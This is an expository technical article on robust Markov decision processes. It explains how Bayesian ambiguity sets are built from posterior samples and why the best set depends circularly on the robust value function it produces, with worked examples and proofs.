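# Ambiguity sets that depend on the optimal policy: the circular dependency in robust Markov decision processes and the ways to resolve it

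## Robust decision-making from limited data

A robust Markov decision process is a mathematical model for choosing a sequence of actions when the probabilities of their consequences are themselves uncertain. It is useful when people plan from past records, as in medical care or agriculture. The records give only rough estimates of these probabilities, and a plan that treats the estimates as exact can fail badly. The robust model replaces the single estimate with a set of plausible probabilities, called the ambiguity set, and the best plan is the one that performs best under the worst member of that set. A larger set makes the plan safer but more pessimistic, so much research concerns how small the set can be. However, the smallest adequate set depends on the optimal plan, which is itself computed from the set.

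The underlying model is a Markov decision process (MDP) with $S$ states and $A$ actions. At each step, an agent observes the current state $s$, takes an action $a$, collects a known reward $r_{s,a}$ and moves to a random next state with probabilities given by the vector $p_{s,a}$. In one standard test problem, the states are degrees of wear in a machine and the actions are two kinds of repair. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every state. A discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$ makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$.

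The value function $v$ of a policy gives the expected discounted sum of rewards from each state onward. It satisfies

$$v(s) = r_{s,a} + \gamma\, p_{s,a}^{\mathsf T} v, \qquad a = \pi(s),$$

which is to say that the value of a state equals the reward now plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow. The right-hand side is the Bellman update of $v$, and $T^\pi v$ is a convenient shorthand for it. The return $\rho(\pi, P)$ of a policy under transition probabilities $P$ is the average of its value function over the starting states.

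If the transition probabilities are known, textbook methods find the best policy. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, study the case where they are unknown and the planner has only a fixed dataset of observed transitions, with no simulator and no chance to experiment further. In one small example, the dataset holds ten transitions out of one state under one action, of which three lead to state 1, two to state 2 and five to state 3. The obvious estimates are the frequencies 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, but with only ten observations they could be far from the true probabilities. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, warns that optimal policies are quite sensitive to such errors and that ignoring them can seriously degrade performance.

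### Planning against the worst case

A robust MDP is a game between the planner and an imagined adversary. The planner picks a policy, and the adversary then picks the transition probabilities from the ambiguity set $\mathcal P$ that hurt this policy most:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal P}\ \rho(\pi, P).$$

Robust MDPs with arbitrary ambiguity sets are intractable in general. Even computing the inner minimum for a fixed policy is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every such problem in a reasonable time (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026, *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, citing earlier work). The usual remedy is to require that the set be rectangular, which means that each state-action pair has its own set $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ and the adversary's choice in one set does not restrict its choice in any other. Asadi, Chatterjee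 and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs*, justify this assumption on the grounds that it fits data in which each state-action pair has its own sample of transitions and preserves the step-by-step structure that makes MDPs solvable.

Rectangularity lets the adversary choose freely in each state, which can make the model too pessimistic. If one unknown cause, such as a humid climate, speeds up wear in every state of the machine, the errors in the estimates move together, and the adversary can pick a worse combination of probabilities than could really occur. Letting the adversary vary its choice over time is mostly harmless. In Iyengar's infinite-horizon model, the adversary may choose differently at every visit to the same state, whereas the true probabilities usually stay the same. But Iyengar proved that when the planner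 uses a stationary policy, one that prescribes the same action at every visit to a state, an adversary who must commit to one choice does exactly as much damage as one who can vary it.

The most common shape for $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ is a ball in the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two vectors:

$$\mathcal P_{s,a} = \{\, p : \|p - \bar p_{s,a}\|_1 \le \psi_{s,a} \,\},$$

where $p$ ranges over probability vectors. The centre $\bar p_{s,a}$ is the planner's best estimate and the radius $\psi_{s,a}$ measures how far the adversary may stray from it. Moving an amount $\epsilon$ of probability from one state to another changes two entries and so uses up $2\epsilon$ of the radius. The adversary's best move is therefore easy to describe: take $\psi/2$ of probability away from the most valuable next states and put it on the least valuable one. Take the frequencies 0.3, 0.2 and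 0.5 as the centre, set the radius to 0.4, and suppose the three next states are worth 1, 2 and 3. The average value at the centre is 2.2. The adversary shifts 0.2 from state 3 to state 1, which gives the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 and an average of 1.8. With different values for the states the adversary would have shifted probability elsewhere, so which part of the ball matters depends on the value function.

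Putting this inner minimum into the ordinary update gives the robust Bellman update:

$$(\widehat T v)(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p \in \mathcal P_{s,a}} \left( r_{s,a} + \gamma\, p^{\mathsf T} v \right).$$

Iyengar showed that this operation is a contraction. If two value functions differ by at most $c$ in any state, then for any fixed $p$ the averages $p^{\mathsf T}v$ also differ by at most $c$. Discounting reduces this bound to $\gamma c$, and taking the minimum and maximum does not increase it. Repeating the update, which is called value iteration, therefore converges from any starting point to a unique fixed point, a function that the update leaves unchanged. This function is the robust value function, and the policy that attains the maximum in each state is the optimal robust policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$, forty-four updates reduce the initial error by a factor of more than 100.

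Speed is no longer the main obstacle. Ho and colleagues solve a related class of robust MDPs, in which the adversary chooses separately for each state but jointly across actions, often only a logarithmic factor more slowly than ordinary MDPs. In *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*, Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026) proved that for L1 sets and a fixed discount factor, the number of arithmetic operations grows polynomially with the numbers of states and actions. All of these methods take the ambiguity set as given.

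### What counts as a safe answer

To decide how large the set should be, the planner needs a measure of how uncertain the transition probabilities are. The Bayesian approach starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible vectors $p_{s,a}$ before any data, and updates it with the dataset to get the posterior. The simplest prior is the Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters behave like counts. Petrik and Russell use a Dirichlet prior with parameters (1, 1, 1) for their ten-transition example, which makes every probability vector equally likely. Adding the observed counts 3, 2 and 5 gives a Dirichlet posterior with parameters (4, 3, 6). Its mean is (0.31, 0.23, 0.46), a little closer to uniform than the raw frequencies, and the third probability has a standard deviation of about 0.13. More elaborate priors let observations in one state inform the estimate for another. The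 constructions below work with any of these priors because they need only random samples from the posterior.

Uncertain transition probabilities make the return of a policy uncertain too. Value at risk (VaR) condenses that uncertainty into one cautious number, the largest number that the uncertain quantity $X$ reaches or exceeds with the required confidence:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{\delta}[X] = \sup\{\, t : \Pr[X \ge t] \ge 1 - \delta \,\}.$$

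Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, have an example small enough to work by hand. A process moves once, to one of three end states, and collects a reward of 0.25, 0.25 or −1 according to where it lands. The posterior over the three probabilities is Dirichlet with parameters (10, 10, 1), so the bad end state has a mean probability of just under 0.05 and the mean return is 0.19. Let $\delta = 0.2$. With 80% posterior probability the chance of the bad end state is at most 0.077, and the return is then at least $0.25 - 1.25 \times 0.077$, or about 0.15. That is the value at risk. (Lobo and colleagues print 0.17, perhaps an estimate from a small posterior sample.)

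A number $\tilde\rho(\pi)$ is a safe return estimate for a policy $\pi$ if the true return reaches or exceeds it with probability at least $1 - \delta$, given the data. Equivalently, the chance that the true return falls short of the number is at most $\delta$. In symbols, with $P^\star$ for the true transition probabilities and $\mathcal D$ for the dataset:

$$\Pr\big( \rho(\pi, P^\star) < \tilde\rho(\pi) \mid \mathcal D \big) \le \delta.$$

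The probability here is over the unknown $P^\star$ with the dataset held fixed, whereas a frequentist guarantee fixes $P^\star$ and treats the dataset as random. The Bayesian guarantee therefore depends on the quality of its prior. A useful estimate must be high enough to act on as well as safe, since any sufficiently low number is safe. A hospital that receives a low estimate for a new treatment policy can keep its current policy or gather more data, but a loose bound could lead it to do either unnecessarily.

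The highest safe estimate for a given policy is the value at risk of its return. Choosing the policy for which this number is largest is the percentile criterion:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathrm{VaR}_{\delta}\left[\rho(\pi, P^\star)\right].$$

At $\delta = 0.5$ this maximises the median return, and at $\delta = 0$ the worst possible one. A common choice is 0.05. Scoring a single policy is straightforward. We sample many transition models from the posterior, compute the policy's return in each, and take the quantile. Searching over policies is hard, because twenty states with two actions each allow about a million deterministic policies, and the quantile of a total return does not break up into quantiles for the individual steps. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, found some versions of the problem efficiently solvable and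 others "highly intractable". Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, credit them with the result that the version above is NP-hard. A robust MDP is a tractable substitute that maximises a lower bound on the return. The bound is safe if the ambiguity set is right.

### Reading a radius off posterior samples

The standard way to get the set right is to make it a credible region, a set that contains the true transition probabilities with a stated posterior probability. For an L1 ball the construction takes four steps for each state $s$ and action $a$:

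1. Draw $m$ samples of the vector $p_{s,a}$ from the posterior.
2. Average them. The mean is the centre $\bar p_{s,a}$.
3. Compute the L1 distance of every sample from the centre and sort the distances in increasing order.
4. Take as the radius $\psi_{s,a}$ the distance at position $(1 - \delta/(SA))\,m$ in the list, rounded up.

The ball then contains at least a share $1 - \delta/(SA)$ of the samples and, if $m$ is large enough, about the same share of the posterior. (The version of the routine in Petrik and Russell's appendix has plain $\delta$ in the last step, so anyone who runs it must supply the smaller figure. Behzadian and colleagues write the division out.)

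The division by $SA$ comes from the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. The planner wants all $SA$ balls, one for each state-action pair, to contain the true transition probabilities. If each ball misses with probability at most $\delta/(SA)$, then the probability that any ball misses is at most $SA \times \delta/(SA) = \delta$. The rule is convenient because it holds whether or not the misses are independent, but for the same reason it can make the balls larger than necessary.

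RiverSwim, a standard benchmark, has six states and two actions. At 95% overall confidence, each of its twelve balls may miss with probability 0.05/12, or about 0.4%, so with 1,000 samples the radius is the 996th smallest distance. With fifty states and two actions, the permitted miss rate falls to 0.05%, and the radius becomes the largest of the 1,000 distances, which varies a lot from one batch of samples to the next. Behzadian and colleagues concede that the construction becomes impractical with many states and actions.

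### Why a cautious update gives a lower bound

Petrik and Russell prove that a set of this kind makes the robust value a lower bound on the true value, using a lemma that compares two updates. The proof is needed because the adversary minimizes over a single step, while the return accumulates over infinitely many.

A fixed policy $\pi$ has a robust value function $\hat v$, which satisfies $\hat v = \widehat T^\pi \hat v$, and a true value function $v$, which satisfies $v = T^\pi v$. Here $\widehat T^\pi$ is the robust update and $T^\pi$ is the update under the true transition probabilities, both with actions chosen by $\pi$. The lemma states that if $\widehat T^\pi \hat v \le T^\pi \hat v$ in every state, then $\hat v \le v$ in every state.

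To prove it, replace both functions by their updates and then apply the assumption:

$$\hat v - v = \widehat T^\pi \hat v - T^\pi v \le T^\pi \hat v - T^\pi v = \gamma P_\pi (\hat v - v).$$

The last equality holds because both updates contain the same rewards, which cancel. Here $P_\pi$ is the matrix of true transition probabilities under the policy. Let $m$ be the largest entry of $\hat v - v$. Each row of $P_\pi$ sums to one, so every entry of $P_\pi(\hat v - v)$ is a weighted average of the entries of $\hat v - v$ and is at most $m$. By the inequality, every entry of $\hat v - v$ is then at most $\gamma m$, including the largest, so $m \le \gamma m$. Since $\gamma$ is less than one, $m$ cannot be positive, and $\hat v \le v$ everywhere.

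The rewards cancel in the assumption as well, which leaves a condition on one step at a time:

$$\min_{p \in \mathcal P_{s,a}} p^{\mathsf T} \hat v \ \le\ (p^\star_{s,a})^{\mathsf T} \hat v \qquad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a = \pi(s).$$

If the true vector $p^\star_{s,a}$ lies in the ambiguity set, the condition holds because a minimum over a set is no higher than the value at any member. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the credible regions contain all the true vectors simultaneously, so the robust value function of every policy is a lower bound on its true value function. This includes the optimal robust policy, so its robust return is a safe estimate. Behzadian and colleagues later showed that this conclusion requires neither rectangularity nor the union bound, only that the ambiguity set as a whole contains the true transition probabilities with probability $1 - \delta$.

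A safe bound can still be much lower than necessary. In the example with three end states, Lobo and colleagues built the credible region from 100 posterior samples and got a radius of 0.277. The worst vector in the ball gives the bad end state a probability of 0.18, which lowers the guaranteed return to 0.025, compared with a value at risk of about 0.15. The union bound does not contribute to this gap, because there is only one uncertain transition. Under the posterior, the probability of the bad end state exceeds 0.18 only about 2% of the time. The planner asked for 80% confidence and got roughly 98%, because the ball covers errors in every direction, for all value functions, while the lemma requires the inequality only for $\hat v$.

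## Why the best ambiguity set and the value function define each other

Suppose that the planner already knew the value $v$ of every next state. Choosing an ambiguity set would then be easy. Take a single state-action pair, and let $\tilde p$ stand for its true transition vector, which the planner knows only through the posterior. Let $\alpha$ be the risk that the planner accepts at this pair, which is $\delta/(SA)$ under the union bound. The average value of the next state, $\tilde p^{\mathsf T} v$, is an uncertain number with a value at risk of its own. Petrik and Russell point out that the adversary's minimum equals this figure exactly if the ambiguity set is

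$$H(v) = \{\, p : p^{\mathsf T} v \ \ge\ \mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}[\tilde p^{\mathsf T} v] \,\},$$

where $p$ again ranges over probability vectors. Geometrically this is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. The lowest average in the set lies on the boundary, where it equals the value at risk. No larger set gives the exact bound, because any vector outside $H(v)$ has a lower average and would pull the minimum down.

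In the example with ten observed transitions, the posterior is Dirichlet with parameters (4, 3, 6). Suppose $v = (0, 0, 1)$, so that the average is the probability of moving to state 3, and we require 90% confidence at this one pair. The 10% quantile of that probability is about 0.29, so $H(v)$ contains every vector that gives state 3 a probability of at least 0.29. Some of these vectors are absurd, such as the one that makes state 3 certain even though five of the ten transitions went elsewhere. Including that vector does no harm, because the adversary looks for a low average.

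For one known value function, the size of the ambiguity set is irrelevant, so the half-space can be bigger than a credible ball that gives a much worse bound. In the example of Lobo and colleagues with three end states, the half-space contains all vectors that give the bad end state a probability of at most 0.077. It covers about 15% of the triangle of possible vectors, while the ball of radius 0.277 covers about 8%. The half-space guarantees a return of 0.15 and the ball only 0.025, because the ball extends further in the direction that lowers the return. A set containing just one vector on the boundary of the half-space also guarantees 0.15.

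The size of the ambiguity set starts to matter when $v$ may be wrong. By the definition of value at risk, $\tilde p$ lies in $H(v)$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The half-space is therefore a credible region and gives a safe bound for every value function, but the bound is tight only for $v$. For example, if the half-space is built for $(0, 0, 1)$ but the next states are worth $(0, 1, 1)$, the adversary can put a probability of 0.71 on state 1. This leaves an average of 0.29, well below the value at risk of about 0.52. A set containing only the vector (0, 0.71, 0.29) is too small. It gives the exact bound for $(0, 0, 1)$, but for $(0, 1, 1)$ it gives an average of 1, which offers no protection. A useful set is larger than this single vector and smaller than the half-space, and how much of the half-space the planner can remove depends on which value functions need a safe bound.

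### Three requirements

Petrik and Russell compare three answers to that question. The most demanding is that the set $\mathcal P$ be safe for all value functions at once:

$$\Pr\Big( \min_{p \in \mathcal P} p^{\mathsf T} v \le \tilde p^{\mathsf T} v \ \text{ for all } v \Big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The condition "for all $v$" is inside the probability, so a single draw of $\tilde p$ must satisfy the inequality for every value function. Among closed convex sets, only credible regions meet this requirement. If $\tilde p$ falls outside such a set, a hyperplane separates the two, and its normal vector, pointing toward the set, is a value function whose expected value is lower under $\tilde p$ than under any vector in the set.

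A weaker requirement is that the set be safe for each value function taken separately:

$$\text{for all } v: \quad \Pr\Big( \min_{p \in \mathcal P} p^{\mathsf T} v \le \tilde p^{\mathsf T} v \Big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The quantifier over value functions is now outside the probability. For each value function, the bound may fail on a share $\alpha$ of the draws, but these draws can differ between value functions, so the share on which the bound fails for at least one of them can be much larger than $\alpha$. In terms of value at risk, the requirement is that $\min_{p \in \mathcal P} p^{\mathsf T} v \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[\tilde p^{\mathsf T} v]$ for every $v$.

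The weakest requirement has no quantifier. It asks for safety only at $\hat v_{\mathcal P}$, the robust value function that results from solving the robust MDP with the set $\mathcal P$ itself:

$$\Pr\Big( \min_{p \in \mathcal P} p^{\mathsf T} \hat v_{\mathcal P} \le \tilde p^{\mathsf T} \hat v_{\mathcal P} \Big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

A state-action pair with only two possible next states shows the difference. Let $p$ be the probability of moving to the first state, and suppose the 10% and 90% quantiles of its posterior are 0.3 and 0.7. A low $p$ is the danger if the first state is the better one, and a high $p$ if it is the worse one. The interval from 0.3 to 0.7 is safe with 90% confidence in either case, and so for each value function separately, but it contains the true $p$ with a probability of only 80%. To contain it with 90% probability, the interval has to be wider, from about 0.24 to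 0.76 if the posterior is close to normal. If the planner knows that the robust value function ranks the first state higher, the single value 0.3 is enough.

A set can give a 90% guarantee even if it contains the truth less than 90% of the time. Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014), in *Data-Driven Robust Optimization*, warn against assuming otherwise in robust optimization generally. The uncertain quantity can fall outside the set and still satisfy the planner's constraint, so the probability that the set contains the truth usually understates the probability that the guarantee holds. In the example with two next states, a true $p$ of 0.2 lies outside the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, but if the first state is the worse one, the outcome is better than the bound.

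### Why safety for one value function is enough

By the comparison lemma, the bound is safe if the lemma's inequality holds at $\hat v$ for every state and action, even if the inequality fails at other value functions.

This argument works only if $\hat v$ is a fixed vector. If $\hat v$ could vary with the true transition probabilities, it might be a value function for which the set gives no protection, and the planner would need a guarantee that covers all value functions at once. In the Bayesian setting, $\hat v$ is constant once the data are in, even if the planner has not yet computed it, because the dataset determines the posterior, the posterior determines the ambiguity set, and the set determines $\hat v$. Petrik and Russell stress that the optimal value function under the true transition probabilities is different, because it depends on $P^\star$ and so remains uncertain.

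A frequentist guarantee treats the dataset as random, so $\hat v$, which depends on the dataset, is also random. Satisfying the requirement at a single value function then no longer gives the desired probability, and Petrik and Russell acknowledge that their approach does not work for planners who need frequentist guarantees.

The planner's gain from dropping the stronger requirements depends on the posterior. Petrik and Russell remark that the choice of prior can make this gain arbitrarily large or small.

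### The loop as two maps

The weakest requirement is the cheapest to meet, but it refers to a value function that the planner obtains only after choosing the set. Two maps describe the situation. One takes an ambiguity set to a value function:

$$\mathcal P \ \longmapsto\ \hat v_{\mathcal P}, \quad \text{the solution of } \hat v = \widehat T_{\mathcal P}\, \hat v.$$

This is the ordinary task of solving a robust MDP, and value iteration performs it reliably. The other map takes a value function to an ambiguity set, for instance by building the half-space for every state and action:

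$$v \ \longmapsto\ H(v).$$

This one is easy as well. The planner draws samples of $\tilde p$, computes the average $\tilde p^{\mathsf T} v$ for each sample, and reads off a quantile. The difficulty lies in making the two agree. The planner wants a value function that comes back unchanged after a trip through both maps:

$$\hat v = \hat v_{H(\hat v)}.$$

Petrik and Russell call this a "difficult dependency loop". A planner who starts from a guess $v_0$ builds a set that is exact for $v_0$, solves the robust MDP and gets some other function $v_1$. The planner's reported bound then depends on $v_1$, but the set was designed for $v_0$. Rebuilding the set for $v_1$ produces a new solution $v_2$, and again the set was not designed for it.

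The circular definition is consistent, because value functions that satisfy the equation exist. This follows from a result of Lobo and colleagues, who merge the two maps into a single update. But standard robust methods treat the maps as separate steps, so a planner who uses them has to choose the set before computing the value function that the set depends on.

### An example with three states

A small problem is enough to show a reasonable guess going wrong. It has no discounting, because the process ends after two moves. From state $a$ the process moves to state $b$ with probability $p$ and otherwise to state $c$. State $b$ pays 10 with probability $q$ and otherwise nothing. State $c$ is worth 5 for certain. The planner has some data about $p$ and $q$, and at the required confidence the posterior quantiles are as follows:

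| Quantity | Low quantile | Mean | High quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$, the chance of moving from $a$ to $b$ | 0.3 | – | 0.7 |
| $q$, the chance that $b$ pays 10 | 0.4 | 0.6 | – |

The natural first guess for the value function uses the mean estimates. State $b$ is then worth $10 \times 0.6 = 6$, more than the 5 at $c$, so the planner guards against a low probability of reaching $b$ from $a$, $p = 0.3$. This choice is right for the guessed values. At $p = 0.3$, the average value of the next state is $0.3 \times 6 + 0.7 \times 5 = 5.3$, and the average under the true $p$ is at least that high with the required confidence.

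But the planner must also make $b$ robust. Its guaranteed value is $10 \times 0.4 = 4$, which is less than the 5 at $c$. The ranking of the two states has flipped, and the danger at $a$ is now a high probability of reaching $b$. With the set built for the first guess, which contains only $p = 0.3$, the robust MDP reports

$$0.3 \times 4 + 0.7 \times 5 = 4.7.$$

The safe figure uses $p = 0.7$ instead:

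$$0.7 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 5 = 4.3.$$

The requirement at the robust value function fails here. With $b$ at 4 and $c$ at 5, the average value after a move from $a$ is $5 - p$, which reaches 4.7 only if $p$ is at most 0.3. If 0.3 is the 10% quantile of $p$, the inequality holds with 10% probability instead of the required 90%. The true return from $a$ may still exceed 4.7, since $q$ is probably higher than 0.4, but the comparison lemma no longer gives any assurance of this.

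A larger set at $a$ changes the value but does not solve the problem. An interval from 0.3 to 0.5 gives 4.5, which is still too high. The full half-space for the first guess contains every $p$ from 0.3 to 1, and the worst case under the new ranking is $p = 1$, which gives 4. This bound is safe, as half-space bounds always are, but it is below 4.3 because it guards against a certain move to $b$, which is very unlikely under the posterior. So a wrong guess makes the bound either unsafe or loose, depending on how far the set extends in directions that seemed not to matter.

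Such reversals happen because robustness lowers the value of states with scarce data more than that of well-understood states. A state that looks best on average may therefore look worst once the planner allows for errors in its transition probabilities, and this changes which errors are dangerous one step earlier. Starting from the mean estimates ignores the penalties that cause the reversal, although those estimates are easy to compute.

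Here the planner can avoid the error by working backwards. The value of $b$ does not depend on $a$, so the planner can first settle on 4 for state $b$, then see that high values of $p$ are the harmful ones, and get 4.3 directly. Most decision problems have no such order. In RiverSwim, the states are positions in a river and the swimmer can move both ways, so the value of each position depends on the values of its neighbours, and theirs depend on it.

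### A different kind of dependence

In the example, the planner's choice of set changes which errors would hurt, but the true $p$ and $q$ stay the same. In other problems, the decision alters the uncertainty itself. *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2026) studies a seller who sets prices and stock levels together, where a higher price lowers average demand, and a firm whose choice of sites affects how many customers want its service. The ambiguity set depends on the decision because customers respond to it, and this would remain true with unlimited data. The loop in robust MDPs, by contrast, disappears with unlimited data because the posterior shrinks to a point. *Policy-Conditioned Uncertainty Sets for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Tirinzoni et al., 2018) builds its set from trajectories generated by a known reference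 policy and fixes it before searching for the best policy, so despite the name, the set does not depend on the solution. It bounds averages of features over whole trajectories, whereas a rectangular set would bound each state and action separately.

### Why intersecting the half-spaces can fail

The planner could try to avoid this circularity by building the ideal half-space $H(v)$ for every possible value function $v$ and keeping only the vectors that lie in all of these half-spaces. If this intersection gave the exact bound for every value function, it would also do so for $\hat v$, and the planner would not need to know $\hat v$ in advance.

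This works when there are two possible next states, because which direction of error is worse depends only on how the two states rank. That leaves two half-spaces to consider, which in the three-state example are $p \ge 0.3$ and $p \le 0.7$. Their intersection, the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, gives the exact value at $a$ in both cases, 5.3 if $b$ is worth 6 and 4.3 if $b$ is worth 4.

With three or more next states the intersection can be too small. Consider a posterior with only three possible transition vectors, each with probability one third:

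$$(0.6,\ 0.2,\ 0.2), \qquad (0.2,\ 0.6,\ 0.2), \qquad (0.2,\ 0.2,\ 0.6).$$

Suppose the required confidence is two thirds, so the value at risk is the middle of the three averages. For the value function $(0, 1, 1)$ the averages are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, and the value at risk is 0.8. The half-space therefore contains only vectors that give states 2 and 3 a combined probability of at least 0.8, which leaves at most 0.2 for state 1. By symmetry, the value function $(1, 0, 1)$ leaves at most 0.2 for state 2, and $(1, 1, 0)$ leaves at most 0.2 for state 3. The entries of a vector in all three half-spaces would add up to at most 0.6, but probabilities must add up to one, so the intersection is empty.

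The intersection can be empty even at 95% confidence, for example with twenty next states and twenty equally likely vectors that each favour a different state in the same way. Each half-space excludes a slice of the posterior with probability at most $\alpha$. Excluding one slice is harmless for the value function that produced it, but excluding many slices from different directions can together remove vectors that the adversary needs.

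An empty set is at least easy to notice. The more dangerous case is an intersection that looks usable and gives a bound that is too high for some value functions. A short argument shows when this happens. Let $\mathcal I$ be the intersection. Since $\mathcal I$ lies inside $H(v)$ for every $v$,

$$\min_{p \in \mathcal I} p^{\mathsf T} v \ \ge\ \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[\tilde p^{\mathsf T} v].$$

Safety for $v$ requires the opposite inequality, so the intersection is safe for every value function only if the two sides are equal for every $v$. The left side is a minimum of linear functions of $v$, so it is concave, meaning that its value at an average of value functions is at least the average of its values at each of them. Equality therefore requires the right side to be concave too. If it is not, the two sides differ for some $v$, and for that $v$ the intersection gives a higher guarantee than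 the posterior supports.

Value at risk is often not concave. In the example with three vectors, the functions $(0, 1, 1)$, $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(1, 1, 0)$ each have a value at risk of 0.8. Their average equals two thirds in every state, so its value at risk is two thirds under any transition probabilities, whereas concavity would require at least 0.8.

Gupta (2015) proved in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that a smallest convex set that is safe for each value function separately exists if and only if the value at risk is concave in $v$. When this set exists, it gives the exact bound for every $v$. (Gupta works with costs and upper quantiles, so the condition appears there as convexity.) Gupta also showed that for Dirichlet posteriors, the usual choice for transition probabilities, the condition always holds with two outcomes but fails for some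 datasets when there are three or more. The three-vector posterior is thus an extreme case of a problem that also occurs with standard models.

The condition does hold for a normal posterior. The value at risk is then the mean of $\tilde p^{\mathsf T} v$ minus a fixed multiple of its standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[\tilde p^{\mathsf T} v] = \bar p^{\mathsf T} v - z_{1-\alpha} \sqrt{v^{\mathsf T} \Sigma\, v},$$

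where $\bar p$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the posterior, and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the corresponding quantile of the standard normal distribution. The square root is a convex function of $v$, so subtracting it leaves a concave one. But transition probabilities cannot be exactly normal, since they lie between zero and one, and the approximation is poorest with little data, which is when planners most need a robust method. Bertsimas and colleagues describe value at risk as typically non-convex in their setting, and Gupta considers the known sufficient conditions too restrictive to be useful in practice.

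A set that is safe for every value function must therefore be larger than the intersection, and Gupta constructs such sets from concave lower bounds on the value at risk. Petrik and Russell instead make the set safe only for a short list of plausible value functions.

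## Building one set that is safe for a finite list of value functions

An ambiguity set is safe for a given value function if it contains one sufficiently bad transition vector, because that vector keeps the adversary's minimum low whatever else the set contains. To make one set safe for a short list of value functions, the planner can therefore look for a small set with at least one bad enough vector for each of them. Petrik and Russell find such a set by linear programming (minimizing a linear function under linear constraints), which standard software does quickly.

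### One bad enough vector

Take a single state-action pair again, with uncertain transition vector $\tilde p$ and accepted risk $\alpha$, and write $g(v)$ for $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[\tilde p^{\mathsf T} v]$. The vectors that are bad enough for $v$ form the set

$$K(v) = \{\, p : p^{\mathsf T} v \le g(v) \,\}.$$

$K(v)$ and the half-space $H(v)$ lie on opposite sides of a shared boundary. The doctoral dissertation *Learning to Act with Robustness* (Russel, 2021), which includes this work, describes $K(v)$ as "almost a complement" of the optimal set. $K(v)$ is never empty. It always contains the vector that puts probability 1 on the worst state, since no average can be lower than that state's value.

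One reviewer of Petrik and Russell's paper complained that the text does not explain why the sets have to take this form. The reason is that $K(v)$ gives an exact test of safety. A closed set $\mathcal P$ satisfies

$$\Pr\Big( \min_{p \in \mathcal P} p^{\mathsf T} v \le \tilde p^{\mathsf T} v \Big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

if and only if $\mathcal P$ and $K(v)$ have a vector in common.

Suppose $\mathcal P$ and $K(v)$ share a vector $\hat p$. The minimum of $p^{\mathsf T} v$ over $\mathcal P$ is at most $\hat p^{\mathsf T} v$, which is at most $g(v)$. By the definition of value at risk, $\tilde p^{\mathsf T} v$ is at least $g(v)$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so it is also at least the minimum with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Conversely, suppose the inequality above holds, and let $\hat p$ minimize $p^{\mathsf T} v$ over $\mathcal P$. Then $\tilde p^{\mathsf T} v$ is at least $\hat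 p^{\mathsf T} v$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Since $g(v)$ is the largest number with this property, $\hat p^{\mathsf T} v \le g(v)$, so $\hat p$ lies in $K(v)$.

The test checks whether the bound is safe, not how tight it is. If $\mathcal P$ only touches the boundary of $K(v)$, the adversary's minimum equals $g(v)$ and the bound is exact. If $\mathcal P$ extends further into $K(v)$, the bound is still safe but lower than it needs to be.

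### Finding the quantile

The planner computes $g(v)$ from $m$ posterior samples by sorting their averages $p^{\mathsf T} v$ in increasing order and taking the one at position $\lfloor \alpha m \rfloor + 1$. At least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the averages are then greater than or equal to $g(v)$. For RiverSwim at 95% overall confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05/12, so with 1,000 samples $g(v)$ is the fifth smallest average.

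$g(v)$ has to be a low quantile of the samples. Petrik and Russell describe it as the "$1-\delta/(SA)$ quantile" of the sorted samples, which is correct only if the samples are sorted from highest to lowest. Most readers would take the phrase to mean a value near the highest. The notation in the conference proceedings version can mislead in the same way. There Petrik and Russell define $K(v)$ by the value at risk at level $1-\delta/(SA)$, although elsewhere in the paper the level is the small probability of falling short.

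Taking the wrong end of the list would be a serious error. Under the Dirichlet posterior (4, 3, 6) from the ten observed transitions, the probability of moving to state 3 has a 10% quantile of about 0.29 and a 90% quantile of about 0.64. A planner who used the 90% quantile would report a guarantee of 0.64 that holds with probability 10% instead of 90%.

The paper's poster uses a clearer term, "lower 80%-quantile", for the number that the average next-state value is at least equal to with 80% probability. In its example, the posterior is Dirichlet with parameters (5, 7, 2) and the next states are worth 10, 5 and −1. Petrik and Russell report 5.8 for this quantile and 2.1 for the bound from a credible ball. The exact posterior gives a quantile of about 5.1, lower than they report but still far above the credible ball's bound.

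### The smallest ball that meets every K(v)

Let $V$ be the candidate set, the finite list of value functions for which the planner wants protection. For any possible centre $\theta$, the L1 distance to the nearest vector in $K(v)$ is the radius that a ball around $\theta$ needs in order to be safe for $v$. The radius that covers the whole list is the largest of these distances:

$$f(\theta) = \max_{v \in V}\ \min_{q \in K(v)} \|q - \theta\|_1.$$

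Petrik and Russell choose the centre that makes this radius as small as possible:

$$L(V) = \{\, p : \|p - \theta^\star\|_1 \le \psi^\star \,\}, \qquad \psi^\star = \min_\theta f(\theta) = f(\theta^\star).$$

The ball is safe for every $v$ in the list because the vector in $K(v)$ nearest to $\theta^\star$ is at most $\psi^\star$ away and so belongs to the ball. The ball is safe for each value function separately, which is enough if the robust value function is in the list.

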